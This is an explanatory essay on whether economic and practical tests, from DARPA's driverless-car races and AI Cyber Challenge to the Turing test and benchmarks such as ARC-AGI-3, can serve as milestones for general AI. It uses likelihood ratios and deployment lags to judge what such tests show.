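# Real-World Economic Tasks as Milestones for General AI

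## What a milestone for general AI has to tell us

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, including work it was not specifically built for. Researchers have long looked for a practical way to recognise such a system, and many of their proposals are economic tests, such as winning a contest at some useful task, holding an ordinary job, completing projects that clients pay for, or turning $100,000 into $1 million. These tests are appealing because anyone can see whether the machine has succeeded, but it is much harder to say what success would prove.

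People want an observable event because they disagree about what the term means. Mark Gubrud, who first used it in a 1997 paper, meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used for any task that would otherwise need human intelligence, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with tests adapted from human psychology. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the nonprofit ARC Prize instead describes a general system as one that could learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does.

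The same machine can count as general AI under one of these definitions and not under another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, against five families of definition, the claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on psychological testing or learning efficiency, and it could not be settled under the economic ones without evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the individual results are open to dispute, but more evidence about the machines would not by itself remove the conflict between definitions.

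The dispute became very public in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, largely agreed. Neither named a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Researchers whom Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* disagreed with each other. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says AGI arrived with the early large language models, which could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading.

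The vagueness of "AGI" was a contractual problem for OpenAI and Microsoft, because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes attempts to define the term. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which no court could easily apply. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed to a more concrete test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI once it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and in April 2026 the companies signed new terms that, on Willison's reading,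 ended the clause. Accountants could have checked the profit figure, but a company might earn $100 billion from an excellent narrow product without ever building a general one.

### The vocabulary of testing

An operational test replaces the question "is it intelligent?" with a task that people can see a system complete. The best-known example is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in written conversation. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. ARC-AGI-3, for example, consists of 135 puzzle games that come without instructions.

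Economic tests usually involve agents, which are AI models that use tools over many steps to reach a goal. A coding agent, for example, finds a fault in a program, edits the code and runs it again until it works. In an end-to-end test, the AI carries out a whole project from instruction to result. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed one such test, which would give an AI $100,000 and see whether it can make $1 million. A milestone is a dated, checkable event that people take as evidence of how close general AI, or its effects, has come, such as the 1997 defeat of the world chess champion by IBM's computer Deep Blue.

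### Four uses of a test

People want milestone tests to answer at least four different questions, and they often don't say which one they mean. The first is whether a system has general ability. A pass shows this only if it is sufficient, meaning that no system without general ability could pass. The second is whether a system lacks general ability. A failure shows this only if passing is necessary, meaning that every general system would pass. The third is whether general AI is near, which requires a leading indicator, a measure that changes before general AI arrives. The fourth is whether the economy is about to change. For that, the result has to track what firms can do with the system, whether or not it is general.

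ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games designed so that failure would be informative. Ordinary people can solve every game, so a system that cannot solve them lacks something that people have. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Lukas Donkers, a game developer on the project, explained that an unsolved benchmark is strong evidence that AGI does not exist yet, but solving the benchmark does not show that AGI exists. At the time, in spring 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

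The low scores were sound evidence that AGI had not arrived, at least on ARC Prize's own definition, but they were a poor guide to how soon scores would rise. Donkers personally expected that only a system from a completely new paradigm would ever master the games. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. With that software it also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize called this meaningful progress but declined to call the model AGI because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) agreed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and predicted plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

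Chess was an even worse guide. Computers reached superhuman chess in the late 1990s but took another twenty years to match people at Go, using a completely different method. Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter of the OECD volume *AI and the Future of Skills*, uses this gap to argue that performance at one task is a poor indication of what else AI can do. Failing to beat a world chess champion would have been equally uninformative, because almost no human can do it either.

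Measuring progress toward general AI is also different from forecasting its economic effects. Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-4 at 27% of the way to their standard and GPT-5 at 57%, but they add that their score does not directly predict automation. Davis gives a reason in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, another chapter of the OECD volume. New technology often transforms a process instead of doing what the workers used to do, so a machine's usefulness may not depend on whether it reaches human level. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a field study in which a generative AI assistant raised the average productivity of customer-support staff. The gain could be measured without establishing whether the assistant was general. Burnell and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, want both cognitive tests to explain why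 a system fails and end-to-end tests of real workflows to predict economic impact.

### How far a pass should change one's mind

Passing a test is rarely strictly necessary or sufficient for general ability, so it is more useful to ask how much a result should change our belief that an AI has it. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the result if the AI has general ability, divided by the probability of the same result if it doesn't. Multiplying the prior odds that the AI has general ability by this ratio gives the updated odds.

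Suppose an observer thinks a certain system has a 20% chance of being general. Suppose also that a general system would pass the test 80% of the time and a narrow one 10% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 8. Out of 100 systems like this one, 16 of the 20 general ones and 8 of the 80 narrow ones would pass. Since 16 of the 24 that pass are general, a pass should raise the observer's estimate to 67%.

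If narrow systems instead pass half the time, they produce 40 passes, while the general systems still produce 16. A pass then raises the belief that a system is general to only 29%. These numbers are all illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real test. The table also shows how a failure would change that belief, and it includes a test that a general system almost never fails.

| Chance that a general system passes | Chance that a narrow system passes | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
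|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| 80% | 50% | 29% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% | 33% | 0.5% |

The bottom row describes the kind of test that ARC Prize set out to build. A system that fails is almost certainly not general, but a pass leaves the observer fairly unsure. In the top two rows, the general system performs equally well, and the rows differ only in how easily a narrow system can pass, which can't be determined from the score alone.

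*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner et al., 2025) draws on the psychologist Paul Meehl's related warning that a theory gains real support only from a test it could easily have failed. The paper discusses studies that gave language models a standard personality questionnaire and compared their average scores with those of people. Human averages are close to the middle of the scale, but a model that gives the same answer to every question can also score near the middle, because the scoring reverses some of the questions. A model is therefore about as likely to have a human-looking average without a personality as with one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

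The calculation simplifies by treating general ability as something a system either has or lacks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel with five levels of generality, the highest being a system that can do every human cognitive task in every domain. One can repeat the calculation for any of these levels. Passing the same milestone may be good evidence that a system has reached a modest level, but almost no evidence that it has reached the highest.

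### Why a machine's pass means less than a person's

People tend to underestimate how often a narrow system could pass a test, because they are used to testing people. Davis points out that human tests rest on the assumption that everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence. A good human Go player will still play well on a board of 20 by 20 lines instead of the usual 19 by 19, but a champion Go program of the kind Davis had in mind could not even represent such a board. Likewise, a person who translates well from English into French can presumably answer a question in French, but a translation program could not.

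Davis wrote when GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was the state of the art, and some of these examples are now out of date because current models translate and converse equally readily. The faulty inference is still a problem. When a person passes an exam, the examiner can reasonably assume they have related abilities, since these usually occur together in people, but a machine's related abilities have to be checked. Sühr and colleagues identify the property to check as measurement invariance, which means that a person and a machine with the same underlying ability should have the same distribution of scores. Without it, a machine's score on a human exam can't be interpreted in the same way as a person's.

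Hernández-Orallo also warns that when people say AI can do both A and B, they often mean that one system does A and another does B. The AGI Society ran into this problem with GPT-6 Astra. Within days of the claims about AGI, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model had produced the proof and Astra was then used to formalise and verify it, so the proof itself cannot count towards Astra's generality.

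Performance is also uneven within a single system. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* takes as its most direct evidence a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) calls human intuitions about how AI performance carries over between tasks "dramatically off the mark".

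Among language models released between 2019 and 2025, a high score on one benchmark was a good predictor of high scores on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected the scores of 39 such models and found that every pair of scores across eight benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. On a set of four benchmarks, a single common factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, whereas such a factor typically explains 40% to 60% in human testing. Some of this is because newer models were better at everything. The share also fell to 64% once models specialised in reasoning appeared, although that figure is based on only four models. It is also unclear how far the correlations extend to work that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

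One remedy is to require success at many substantially different tasks. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Two tests that each have a likelihood ratio of 8 would together raise the observer's confidence that a system is general from 20% to 94%, but only if passing one test makes a narrow system no more likely to pass the other. If both tests reward the same specialized skill, the second adds much less evidence.

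### What happens when developers aim at the test

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. In AI, developers who build or train a system for a known test can raise its score without improving its general ability as much.

In the worked example, this is what moves a test from the top row of the table to the middle one. Hernández-Orallo reports that whenever researchers got hold of a new type of IQ problem, someone soon built a system that excelled at it and could do nothing else. Similarly, the Winograd Schema Challenge used sentences with ambiguous pronouns that were supposed to require common sense, but several programs did very well by exploiting statistical patterns in the wording. When this happens, researchers replace the benchmark with a harder one and the cycle starts again. Krakauer notes that laboratories optimise against known benchmarks,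 a feedback loop he thinks is absent from psychological testing.

Keeping test items secret helps to some extent. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test items and an independent audit of the results. ARC Prize published only 25 of its 135 games, and it asks developers whether they have trained on its puzzles. This makes it hard to memorise the answers, but a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar games, and nobody could tell from the score.

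## The DARPA challenges and what followed them

Some tests are designed to give developers a goal. Between 2004 and 2007, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, held three races for driverless cars, with cash prizes for the winners. Nineteen years have passed since the last race, long enough to compare what people expected with what happened. Few other practical tests of AI have such a long record.

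### Two races across the desert

The races grew out of a goal Congress set in the defence act for fiscal year 2001, which was to make one third of operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015 (Buntz, 2025, *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21*). *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Urmson, 2015) reports that the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded in 2002 that the military could not reach this goal and should pursue other strategies. Chris Urmson had worked on Carnegie Mellon University's entries before he joined Google's driverless-car programme. DARPA offered a prize because it wanted ideas from outside the usual defence contractors.

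The first race took place on 13 March 2004. Each vehicle had ten hours to drive 142 miles across the Mojave Desert, from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, with nobody on board and no remote control. The first team to finish in time would receive $1 million. Fifteen vehicles set out and none finished. DARPA (2014) gives the best distance as 7.5 miles, and Buntz adds that the leading vehicle got stuck on a rock.

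DARPA announced a second race the next day and later doubled the prize. Of the 195 teams that entered, 23 reached the final. On 8 October 2005, nineteen months after the first race, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course in southern Nevada. Stanford University's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. The results of the first race had been a poor guide to how soon a machine would cross the desert.

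Much of Stanley's speed came from learning to recognize drivable ground with its camera. The car carried five lidar units, sensors that measure distance by timing reflected laser light, and Buntz puts their range at 30 to 40 metres. A car that can judge the ground only that far ahead has to drive slowly. Stanley's software therefore learned how the ground that the lidar had found drivable appeared in camera images, then searched for similar ground farther ahead. Another learned model estimated how bumpy the terrain was and slowed the car when necessary.

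Maps were important too. DARPA gave every team a rough map of the route, and several of the successful teams added data from other public sources, including high-resolution aerial images. Following GPS points would not have been enough, because late in the race the route ran along a cliff-edge road called Beer Bottle Pass, where the corridor DARPA had marked differed from the drivable track. Stanley's planning software kept shifting the car sideways within the corridor. According to the team's paper, which Buntz quotes, driving 66 centimetres farther to the left would have been fatal in many places.

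Neither desert race involved moving traffic. When Stanley caught up with Carnegie Mellon's H1ghlander, the organisers paused H1ghlander, so Stanley only had to drive around a stationary vehicle.

### A staged city

The third race, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, added traffic. Teams had to drive 60 miles around a former air force base in Victorville, California, while merging, overtaking, parking and taking their turn at junctions. DARPA describes it as the first time autonomous vehicles had interacted with both human-driven and driverless traffic in an urban environment. Teams scored points for their time and for following California's driving rules. Six of the 11 finalists finished. Boss, from Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Racing team, took just over four hours and won $2 million. Stanford's new car, Junior, finished nineteen minutes later.

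The main new piece of equipment was a lidar made by Velodyne. Its spinning head had 64 lasers that together took more than a million distance measurements per second, whereas each unit in the desert races had scanned a single plane. This let a car build a precise model of its surroundings while it drove. Digital maps were even more valuable in town than in the desert. With a map of the lanes, a car could predict where other vehicles would go and check the right direction at a junction, and it needed less computing power to do so.

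Even so, the staged city was much easier than a real one. It had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. The organisers supplied a map of the roads, hired the people who drove the other cars, and held the event in dry desert weather. The cars had to obey only some of the rules that human drivers follow. They carried no passengers, so the teams didn't have to make riders feel safe, collect fares or let people out at awkward kerbs. A team could also win by driving well for a few hours on one day, without showing that it could do so every day for years, as a taxi company must.

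### What people expected

The congressional deadline arrived first, and the military missed it. In 2014, a year before the target date, DARPA's account of what the races had led to listed vehicles that contractors had developed or were still developing for the Marine Corps, but nothing close to a third of the ground fleet. The National Research Council had made a better forecast in 2002, before the first race. That forecast was still worth keeping after the success of 2005, which might easily have led a reader to abandon it.

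Google took up the technology in 2009, and within about five years its cars had driven more than 700,000 miles autonomously on public roads. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience driverless cars within five years. This proved partly true in 2017, when Google's programme, by then a separate company called Waymo, began carrying members of the public around Phoenix, though with an employee behind the wheel. Urmson wrote that driver assistance systems and self-driving vehicles would both become commonplace "in the coming years", but only driver assistance did so fairly soon.

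Other companies made bolder promises. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in a ride-hailing service by 2021, but in 2022 it ended its support for the driverless-car company Argo AI. Elon Musk predicted in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small pilot in Austin in June 2025, Buntz reports.

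Most of these forecasters knew the technology well, and some had ridden in the cars. They had probably watched a machine handle nearly all of an ordinary drive and assumed that the rest would take a few more years. DARPA's *Grand Challenge*, a short official history, is more cautious about dates. It credits the races with helping to create a research community that would make fleets of autonomous cars nearly certain in the first quarter of the century. That prediction barely came true. Waymo began offering paid driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, and its service still covered only a handful of American cities at the end of 2025.

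### Robotaxis in late 2026

Growth after 2020 was slow at first and then very fast. In February 2023, Waymo (2023) published results from its first million miles without a human driver. The total reached 7.1 million by October 2023, 96 million by June 2025 and, according to Waymo, 271.3 million by June 2026. Paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in the spring of 2026, as Oh notes in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Pichai (2026), Alphabet's chief executive, confirmed the 500,000 figure in *Q1 2026 earnings call* and said weekly rides had doubled in less than a year.

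Waymo was operating in six metropolitan areas when it announced a $16 billion investment round in February (Waymo, 2026). By the end of October it was in 15 American cities, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Waymo discloses little about its exact fleet sizes, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), a German-language blog post, relays Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. With the smaller cities, the total is at least 3,600.

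Companies still find it hard to predict their own growth. In its review of 2025, Waymo (2025) said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the California regulator's data and finds about 357,000 driverless rides a week in the state in September, a record but only 8% above the previous weekly peak in April. By Bloomberg's estimate, San Francisco and Los Angeles have a little under 60% of Waymo's cars. If the cars elsewhere are equally busy, the national total in September was roughly 600,000 rides a week.

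The cars also still depend on people. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff helped its cars in California about four times for every 100 rides, and 47.9% of the miles those cars drove there had no rider aboard. The company had stopped using freeways for more than two months that spring and summer. It is also unclear when the business will pay for itself. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion, although other ventures account for part of both figures.

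Waymo's cars covered about 175 million miles in the year to June 2026. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounted for fewer than one mile in 17,000. China also has a large service, Baidu's Apollo Go, which reported 1.4 million rides in the first quarter of 2025.

### How long deployment took

Deployment lag is the time between passing a test and routine use of the ability in the economy. The table shows it in calendar years, starting from each of the two races that vehicles finished.

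| What followed | Year | Years after the 2005 race | Years after the 2007 race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google starts its driverless-car programme | 2009 | 4 | 2 |
| The public can pay for a ride with nobody at the wheel | 2020 | 15 | 13 |
| Waymo provides 50,000 paid rides a week | 2024 | 19 | 17 |
| Waymo provides 500,000 paid rides a week | 2026 | 21 | 19 |

The 2007 race is the better starting point for robotaxis, since it at least had traffic and junctions. Measured from then, the first public service took 13 years and a large one took 19. An investor might reasonably treat 2020 or 2024 as the end of the lag. For an economist who wants to know when the ability changes how Americans travel, the lag hasn't ended, because robotaxis account for only one mile in 17,000.

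Progress during the lag was also very uneven. Optimistic forecasts kept failing for 13 years after the Urban Challenge, then weekly rides grew tenfold in under two years. A sceptic who correctly dismissed the promises of 2012 and 2016 but also dismissed similar ones in 2023 would have missed the period when the technology spread.

### Disaster robots

DARPA tried the same approach with robots in its Robotics Challenge, a competition to develop machines for responding to natural and man-made disasters. After teams did well in trials in December 2013, DARPA made the final round harder. In the finals, held in Pomona, California, in June 2015, each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks: driving a vehicle, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall, crossing rubble, climbing stairs and a surprise task. The South Korean team KAIST completed all eight in under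 45 minutes and won $2 million. Many other robots fell, sometimes while trying to open the door.

The DARPA Robotics Challenge was a weaker test of autonomy than the driving races, because human operators guided the robots remotely over a deliberately unreliable connection. It was also a poor guide to what robots would do next. In 2025, companies were using small numbers of humanoid robots to carry bins in warehouses and load metal parts in a car factory. These jobs involve repeating the same movement all day on flat indoor floors, and they require much less than the disaster course did. Even so, the robots had only just begun to bring in revenue. Measured from the 2015 finals, the lag before robots did routine disaster work had already reached ten years and had not ended.

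### Software bugs

The interval was far shorter with software. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 and asked teams to build systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. For the finals in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs of the kind that hospitals, banks and utilities rely on. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task, far less than a security specialist charges for a day's work. Team Atlanta won the first prize of $4 million.

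Within a year, Google was selling the same ability. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) told investors that a new Google security model works with an agent called CodeMender to find and fix vulnerabilities, and that the company was bringing both to its security customers. He did not say how many flaws they had repaired, so the size of the effect is unclear. Even so, it took only about eleven months to get from a successful contest to a commercial service, compared with 13 years for driverless taxis.

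Part of this difference depends on which contest one counts from. DARPA had already held the finals of an earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, in August 2016. Seven automatic systems attacked and defended programs running on a simplified operating system written for the contest, and the winner, Mayhem, earned $2 million. Google's product came almost ten years after that event. Like the desert races, the 2016 contest demonstrated working technology in an artificial setting, while the 2025 finals used ordinary software and came much closer to the job itself. A short lag may therefore mean only that the organisers held their contest late, when the technology was nearly ready.

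The language models that the 2025 teams relied on were also already commercial products, so Google did not have to start a programme from nothing after the finals, as it had had to do with cars in 2009.

### Why the lags differ

The timing of the contests can't explain everything. Driving is also much harder to prove safe, because the failures that matter are rare. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues estimate that human drivers have 2.80 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, or roughly one every 357,000 miles. The six vehicles that finished the Urban Challenge drove about 360 miles in total, so they could all have been ten times as dangerous as an average human driver and still have finished without hurting anyone.

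If a car has injury crashes at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without one is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. Human drivers average one injury crash per 357,000 miles, so a car must drive about three times that distance without one, or a little over a million miles, before we can be 95% confident that it is safer than a human driver. Waymo's cars reached their first million miles without a driver in early 2023, more than fifteen years after the Urban Challenge.

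Since a real fleet will have some crashes, it needs more miles than that. Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo's cars had driven 7.1 million miles by October 2023, with 0.41 injury crashes per million miles. That is about three crashes, compared with twenty at the human rate. Deaths take much longer to study because there is only roughly one per 80 million miles on American roads. The same calculation calls for about 240 million miles without a death, a distance that Waymo's fleet passed only in 2026. In its latest analysis, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The company did this analysis itself, but the gap is large enough that moderate errors in the comparison would not erase it.

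Software is different because most mistakes do little harm. A program that looks for flaws can be wrong many times without doing much damage, as long as someone checks its reports. Developers can run a proposed patch against thousands of tests in an afternoon and withdraw it if it causes problems. Once a patch works, copying it costs almost nothing, whereas a robotaxi company entering a new city has to buy cars, find depots and hire maintenance staff.

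A single mistake can also end a company. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, Waymo's main American competitor, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just hit, then dragged her along the street. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the service in December 2024. A developer facing that risk has good reason to wait for overwhelming evidence that its cars are safe, even if they already drive better than most people.

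Regulation clearly slowed some of the later expansion. Waymo needed approval from California's Public Utilities Commission to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego, and didn't get it until August 2026. But regulation can't explain most of the 13 years before the first public service. Arizona had welcomed driverless testing since 2015 and required little permission, yet public service in Phoenix didn't begin until 2020, so the technology was probably the main obstacle until then.

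Driverless trucks in mines support this view. Komatsu put them into commercial service at a Chilean copper mine in 2008, a year after the Urban Challenge, and by 2025 its trucks had moved more than 10 billion tonnes of material. Mines have private roads, fixed routes and no children running into the road. The trucks are huge and dangerous, but the mine can keep people out of their way. DARPA did much the same in Victorville, and the technology came into use almost immediately where the real job resembled the contest.

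The comparison gives a rough way to judge other economic tests. A pass may come only months before commercial use if the test closely matches the conditions of the job and errors are easy to notice and undo. If the job includes rare but seriously harmful events that the test leaves out, years of work may remain even after a flawless performance. Plenty of office work is closer to software than to driving in this respect, but some is not. For example, an AI that keeps a company's accounts correctly for a month has not yet had to handle the unusual transaction that could ruin the company.

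### Prediction and cause

The driving races, which five vehicles finished in 2005 and six in 2007, were good evidence that driverless cars were possible but poor evidence about when they would become common. Teams had specialised for the course, as teams always do, but in this case much of what they built was useful outside it. Urmson describes Google's cars as building on detailed maps, a mixture of lidar, cameras and radar, and machine learning, all of which the successful teams had used in some form.

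The problem with this verdict is that the races were partly responsible for what came after them. DARPA ran them to speed up the technology and hoped to attract people who had never worked on defence projects. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, later launched Google's programme, and Urmson joined it from Carnegie Mellon. Buntz credits the challenge with inspiring David Hall of Velodyne to develop the spinning lidar, which became the industry's standard sensor at about $75,000 apiece. If the races helped recruit the engineers, inspire the sensor and impress the eventual sponsor, it is not very surprising that they "predicted" the industry.

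An earlier demonstration suggests how much this help mattered. By 1997, vehicles using a neural-network steering system and early radar had driven thousands of miles, and that year a consortium successfully demonstrated automated highway driving. Urmson says the technology worked reasonably well. Yet most research on road driving then faded because funding moved to the military and carmakers concentrated on driver assistance, and very little came of the demonstration for years. Unlike the 1997 demonstration, the later races had a large community of engineers and, from 2009, a rich company willing to pay them for more than a decade without a profit.

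This is only one comparison, and computers and sensors improved a great deal between 1997 and 2007, so the later vehicles might have attracted a sponsor even without a prize. DARPA concedes that the effect of its challenges is not easy to quantify. Nobody knows whether Google would have started in 2009, later, or not at all without the races.

The failed race of 2004 is further evidence that the contests were more than forecasts. The best vehicle covered only 7.5 miles, but the failure brought in more teams. Lt. Col. Scott Wadle, DARPA's liaison to the Marine Corps, later said that the first competition "created a community" of engineers, students, off-road racers and inventors. The 2004 result was a poor predictor of the 2005 race, but holding the event helped five vehicles finish that year.

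Both accounts are partly right, and the causal one limits how far the record applies to other milestones. A prize that attracts money and talent can help bring about the future it seems to predict. A test that only measures existing AI systems has no such influence, so the industry that followed the driving races is not a reason to expect one to follow such a test. People's memory of the contests is also biased. The Urban Challenge is famous because robotaxis now exist, while few people outside the field have heard of DARPA's Spectrum Challenge, a radio communication contest with finals scheduled for March 2014.

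On either account, the races were not tests of general ability. Every vehicle that finished was a narrow system, and finishing was only weak evidence that a system was general. Six of the 11 narrow systems in the 2007 final finished the course. If a fully general system would have finished every time, the likelihood ratio for finishing would have been 11 divided by 6, or about 1.8. That would raise a 20% belief that a system is general to only 31%.

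Five vehicles crossed the desert in the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge without anything like a human driver's understanding of the world. A year earlier, when all 15 vehicles failed, an observer might well have supposed that the task required such understanding. Stanford, which won the 2005 race, built a different car for DARPA's urban challenge in 2007.

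## Tests of conversation, coffee-making and college study

The DARPA races only required a vehicle that could drive, but other famous tests were meant to be impossible without general intelligence. *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists four in the order of difficulty that seemed likely at the time: holding a conversation, making coffee in a stranger's house, earning a university degree and doing people's jobs. Machines passed the conversation test first, as expected, but they have not yet passed the coffee test, even though AI can now do much of the written work for a degree.

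### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a game for considering whether machines can think, because he thought it absurd to decide by surveying how people use the words "machine" and "think". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version most researchers use today, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine that both claim to be human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably pick out the person.

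The game seemed to require general ability because a conversation can turn to any subject, including chess, mathematics and poetry. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) recount Turing's forecasts in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. In 1950 he expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. Two years later he said it would take at least 100 years for a machine to pass.

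From 1991 to 2019, the annual Loebner Prize competition gave a bronze medal to the best chatbot entered. It also offered $25,000 for a program that fooled half the judges in text and $100,000 for one that passed a harder test that went beyond text. Nobody won either larger prize.

In 2014 the organisers of an event marking sixty years since Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges a reason to forgive odd answers and gaps in its knowledge. The organisers treated Turing's 70% forecast as a pass mark, so the program only had to fool 30% of the judges. It succeeded because of a well-chosen character and a generous scoring rule, not broad ability.

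### Language models pass

The first convincing pass came in March 2025, when *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported controlled trials with a person and a machine in every game. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and interrogators chose it as the human in 73% of five-minute games. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) later added 15-minute games, in which interrogators chose the newer GPT-5 59% of the time.

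The scores depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 only to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some background information, its score fell to 36%. GPT-4o, another language model, scored 21% with similar instructions, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, scored 23%. GPT-4o could write computer programs, yet it scored no better than ELIZA, which could do almost nothing, so failing this game is very weak evidence that a system lacks general ability.

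The interrogators also rarely asked the kind of questions Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Ignorance was one of the better clues that a witness was a person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making humanlike mistakes, not by showing how much they knew. He and Jones conclude that the game measures humanlikeness. That seems right, since a machine that knows far more than any person has to hide it to win.

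Temtsin and colleagues object that five minutes is too short and that earlier trials departed from Turing's instructions. They set no time limit, and their interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, taking about 14 minutes on average. In Turing's original game between a man and a woman, which they also ran, interrogators were right only 16 times out of 37. The model therefore failed badly by Turing's own standard, which compares how often interrogators are wrong in the two games. But GPT-4-Turbo is an old model, and it was instructed to write formally, whereas GPT-4.5 had succeeded with a character who used slang.

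A Finnish trial in May 2026 tested a newer model without a time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and had it write its own instructions. The researchers added only a rule to match the length of the human's answers. They expected judges to identify the model, because models have seen relatively little Finnish and everyday Finnish differs greatly from formal Finnish. Of the judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Many were misled because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer.

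Because the test had only 36 judges, people may still be able to identify the model as often as two times in three. But the result does answer the complaint that researchers have to tell a model how to seem human. Bergen had said that the models in his study could appear humanlike but might not be able to work out how to do so. About a year after a model first passed the test, a newer one worked this out without being told.

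### Ambiguous pronouns

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 because he was dissatisfied with the Turing contests. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped create the challenge, recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. In one of Levesque's sentences, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," the program has to identify what is too large. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

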